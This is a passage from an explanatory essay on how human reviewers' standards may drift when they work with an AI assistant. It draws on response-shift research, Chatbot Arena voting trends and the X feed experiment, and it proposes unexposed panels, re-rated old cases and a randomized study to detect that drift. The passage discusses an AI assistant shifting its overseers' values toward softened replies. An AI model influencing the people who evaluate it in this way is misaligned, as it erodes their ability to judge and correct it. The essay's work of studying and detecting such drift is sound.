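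Judgments of quality vary more. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate an unchanged research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no overall shift. Individual ratings varied so much that a change smaller than about 4.4 points could be noise. Despite its title, the study is better evidence that single ratings are unreliable than that scientists' standards moved in one direction.

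It also shows how to use an old case to correct later ratings. Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues adjusted an AI system to match the researchers' first ratings and had it select new ideas. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the old one, which could have been mistaken for an improvement. After they subtracted the change in each person's rating of the unchanged idea, the difference was −0.16 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

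Frequent checks can also raise false alarms. If the company ran an independent test with a 5% false alarm rate every month, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Li found that a common method of continuous testing gave false alarms in 75% of cases where nothing had changed, and recommends statistical tests designed for repeated use.

### When people change the meaning of the scale

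Researchers who study quality of life face a similar problem, which they call response shift, a term from 1979 education research. After a programme designed to make people less dogmatic, participants rated themselves as more dogmatic, although interviews suggested that the programme had helped. They had apparently changed their idea of what counts as dogmatic.

Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, define response shift as any observed change that a change in the thing being measured doesn't fully explain. They describe three ways it can happen, which also apply to the reviewer:

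| | A patient | The reviewer | When she compares a frank reply with a softened one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Rates the same back pain 3 instead of 5 after the agony of a kidney stone | Becomes a more lenient marker | She approves more replies but prefers the same ones |
| Reprioritization | Cares more about relationships after a disabling car crash | Puts comfort before frankness | She starts to prefer softened replies |
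| Reconceptualization | Comes to count exhaustion as part of mental health after depression | Takes "what the patient needs" to mean what the patient asks for | Her preference changes where the new meaning matters |

The last column suggests a test. If Helen approves softened replies more often in June but still chooses the frank reply from each pair, she has probably become more lenient. If she now chooses the softened reply, her priorities may have changed, although a new belief about patients could also explain the switch.

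Votes on Chatbot Arena show this difference between approval and comparison. On this public website, people compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The same voters became harsher over time, and harder questions didn't seem to explain the trend. But in 2024, when voters chose a winner, they chose the stronger model as often as before.

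These voters became stricter, so more experience with AI doesn't always make people easier to please. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the voters demanded more of answers or noticed more of their flaws. But the researchers could largely correct for the change by estimating the monthly shift from other pairs of models, which reduced the average trend for each model from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. This worked because the shift affected nearly all models. If Helen became more lenient only about softened replies, the company couldn't correct for it by having her re-rate frank ones.

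Response shift is common but usually modest. Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, reviewed 150 studies. Some response shift appeared in 130 of them, but in only 16.3% of the 4,868 effects tested. Recalibration was typically 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, and changes in priorities or concepts were typically smaller. If reviewers' priorities changed by similar amounts, a company with a dozen reviewers would probably miss the change.

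One way to detect response shift is the then-test, in which people re-rate their earlier condition by their present standard. For example, a patient who rated her fatigue at 6 before chemotherapy might later say that it had really been a 4. But the test relies on memory, and people who expect to have improved may remember the past as worse than it was. The company doesn't have to rely on Helen's memory of the original replies because it can show them to her again.

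Even a reliable measurement doesn't show whether a change was good. Vanier and colleagues list both a person's deep learning and the unconscious adjustment of their preferences to the available options as possible causes of response shift. In all 14 qualitative studies reviewed in *Response shifting*, the researchers inferred response shift, but in ten they also noted possible alternative explanations.

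### What an eight-point difference means

Suppose the company randomly assigns new reviewers to work with or without the assistant, and gives both groups the same sets of replies to rate. These are the shares they approve:

| | January | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed reviewers | 70% | 82% | +12 points |
| Unexposed panel | 70% | 74% | +4 points |
| Difference | 0 points | 8 points | +8 points |

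The panel's rise of 4 points, perhaps caused by new guidelines that both groups received, is an estimate of how much the exposed group would have changed without the assistant. If both groups would have changed by the same amount without it, exposure caused the other 8 points of the exposed group's rise. Random assignment makes this assumption reasonable. It would be much less reasonable if the panel consisted of volunteers who disliked AI.

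The estimate also needs enough data. If each of the four percentages came from 100 independent ratings, the margin of error would be about 17 points either way, compared with about 5 points for 1,000 ratings each. The real margin would probably be wider, because one person's ratings tend to be similar.

Two very different changes could produce the same eight-point gap. Suppose that out of every 100 replies, the exposed reviewers approve 82 and the panel approves 74, and they disagree only about eight softened replies. The eight patients involved might all have months to choose a treatment, and the reviewers might have learned from patients, as Maria did. Or the patients might all have to choose that week, and the reviewers might have changed as Helen did. The gap depends only on the number of approvals, so it doesn't show whether the reasons behind them are good. The panel's 74% isn't necessarily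 the right approval rate.

People sometimes revise their ratings because they have learned something. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), participants re-rated a language model's answers about 44 hours later. Some changed their ratings after running code or trying a recipe that the model gave them.

The company could investigate by verifying everything the exposed reviewers have learned and then telling the panel. If the panel's approval then rose from 74% to 80%, missing information could explain 6 of the 8 points. The other 2 might come from changed values, or from experience that a briefing can't convey. If the panel's ratings didn't change, the company would have more reason to suspect a change in values, but it would still have to ask whether that change was legitimate.

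Comparing reviewers with different backgrounds can help narrow down the cause of a change in their judgments. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people label the same 30 dialogues before and after labelling about 175 others. In each dialogue, someone tries to influence a teenager. The second time, psychologists and communication experts listed more possible consequences of giving in, with the average rising from 2.28 to 3.27. The average for teachers, parents and adolescents hardly changed, from 2.45 to 2.51. The researchers interpret this as growing competence, especially among the experts, but they had no correct answers to check the labels against.

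If the company's professional reviewers were the only people who had changed, the company could likewise ask whether their work had taught them something patients hadn't noticed, or had made them forget what patients care about. Reviewers who use other developers' assistants would help less if those assistants influence people in the same direction, as in the study by Rahman and colleagues.

### Switching X's feed on and off

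If the company found a harmful change, it might try taking the assistant away. People often cite an experiment on the social network X as evidence that this kind of remedy may fail. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues studied 4,965 American users for about seven weeks in 2023. X offered a chronological feed, with posts from accounts the user followed, and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added others. Before the experiment, 24% of participants used the chronological feed and 76% used the algorithmic one. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of the feeds.

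Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on made political attitudes more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, the share who thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable was 5.5 percentage points higher than among those who kept the chronological feed. Among people who had used the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no statistically detectable effect on attitudes (0.02 standard deviations). Neither switch had a significant effect on party allegiance.

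The researchers think the accounts people followed help explain the difference. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some people began to follow those activists. Switching the algorithm off didn't significantly change which kinds of accounts people followed, so the activists' posts could keep appearing in a chronological feed.

But the experiment didn't switch the algorithm on and then off again for anyone, so it didn't directly test whether the conservative shift was reversible. Its two halves involved different people, who had chosen different feeds beforehand. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, but acknowledge that unmeasured differences, such as a desire for control, could explain part of the result. They also asked about policy priorities, Trump and Ukraine only at the end, and had no earlier measurement of long-time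 users' views to show whether the algorithm had ever changed them.

Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), a press summary, says the effects "persist even after users return to a chronological feed". This is a plausible explanation of the results, but the researchers didn't observe it in the experiment. The lack of an effect on party allegiance also doesn't prove that deeper commitments are safe. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that such commitments may take much longer to shift than an experiment lasting several weeks.

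The experiment shows that switching off a source of influence can leave some of its effects in place. If the company withdrew its assistant, reviewers might keep using the phrases it had suggested, and new colleagues might learn from replies it had helped to write. A more complete break may undo more of the influence. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who stopped using Facebook altogether became less politically polarised.

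### What the company could reverse

Retraining the assistant on the January ratings would protect patients while people argue about which standard is better, even if Helen never changed her mind.

Her own values might return if she stopped using the assistant, as people's priorities did within a session in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. But a shift that took five months may not fade as quickly as one that took minutes, and no study has followed overseers long enough to find out.

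The company could also have an assistant argue for frankness, since the chatbot in the study by Teng and colleagues could move people in either direction. If this worked, she would rate replies as she did in January, but the company would have shaped her values a second time. It would be better to show her the January statement, the old replies and the evidence on what happened to patients, then let her decide. If she still preferred softened replies, the company could decline to train on her ratings without claiming she had made a factual mistake.

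### Why these comparisons get harder

People with no exposure to AI are becoming rare, and newcomers to one system may have used others. Chen and colleagues compared people's first recorded votes on Chatbot Arena and found that, for the same pair of models, a first vote was 11.6 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" in August 2024 than in May 2023. The 2024 voters had little or no history on the site, but they had probably already encountered better AI. Similarly, a reviewer who has never used the company's assistant may have used a chatbot at home for years.

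Exposure also spreads through contact. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that social networks affect which ideas people encounter and so what they come to prefer. In the company's example, the unexposed panel's approval rose by 4 points. If the panel picked up this change from exposed colleagues, the assistant's full effect on the exposed reviewers was 12 points, not 8. Keeping the groups in different offices would help, unless both read news written with AI.

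Old verdicts don't have this problem, but someone has to interpret them. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who twice divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled the function of each, with months between the two attempts. The segment boundaries were much the same, but the labels differed. Similarly, a later reviewer might agree that a January reply left out the odds but disagree about whether this was the reason for rejecting it. If the people who interpret the archive have used the assistant for years, their reading of it may have shifted too. Recording the reasons for each verdict and using several interpreters would reduce this risk.

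An unexposed panel may also know less than the people it is checking. According to *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*, people who imagine having an illness or disability usually expect a lower quality of life than patients report. They concentrate on the worst aspects and don't foresee how well people adapt. A panel that had never seen patients absorb bad news might overestimate the harm of either a frank or a softened reply. The company could let panel members talk to patients and read their letters, as long as the assistant didn't choose the letters.

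### Which standard each method serves

Each view of the standard calls for different evidence:

| Standard | Most useful method | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Values held before the system | Dated statements and old cases | Whether the earlier values were better |
| The no-AI baseline | An unexposed panel | What the panel would use instead of the assistant |
| Reflective endorsement | Statements and old verdicts that the reviewer reads and answers | Whether her present values distort her reflection |
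| The way a value changed | Old cases repeated every month, with records of what the assistant did | Which influences are acceptable |
| Human nature and mutual accountability | Reviewers with different backgrounds, including patients | What to do when shared needs conflict |
| Public norms | Dated rules and precedents that different people apply | Whether the rule is fair |

These methods are also useful to people who want standards to keep changing. People can revise a standard deliberately only if they know it has changed, and old verdicts make it easier to return to an earlier standard if the new one turns out badly.

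### The study that would tell most

The most informative study would follow real reviewers whose exposure begins and then ends, a sequence the X experiment left out. A company could randomly assign 300 new reviewers to three groups for a year. One group would work without an AI assistant, another would use one throughout, and the third would use one for six months and then stop.

They would all first rate fifty replies and write down their standards. Each month they would rate hidden copies of old replies and choose between frank and softened versions of new ones. They would also fill in a questionnaire about their values at the start, after six months and at the end. Before a final round of ratings, the researchers would give everyone the same verified facts about patients' outcomes, so that differences in information would be less likely to explain any remaining gap.

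If the assistant had changed the reviewers, the two exposed groups should differ from the unexposed group after six months. If the group that lost the assistant then moved back towards the unexposed group, the change would be at least partly reversible. If it stayed close to the group that kept the assistant, withdrawing the assistant would not be enough to reverse the change, at least within six months. The questionnaires could show whether any lasting difference was limited to softer replies or also affected how much the reviewers cared about frankness elsewhere in their lives.

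Response shift effects are typically small, and the study could miss an effect of that size with 100 people in each group, so several companies might need to combine their results. They would have to begin before all their reviewers had started using an assistant, because they couldn't collect the first ratings afterwards.
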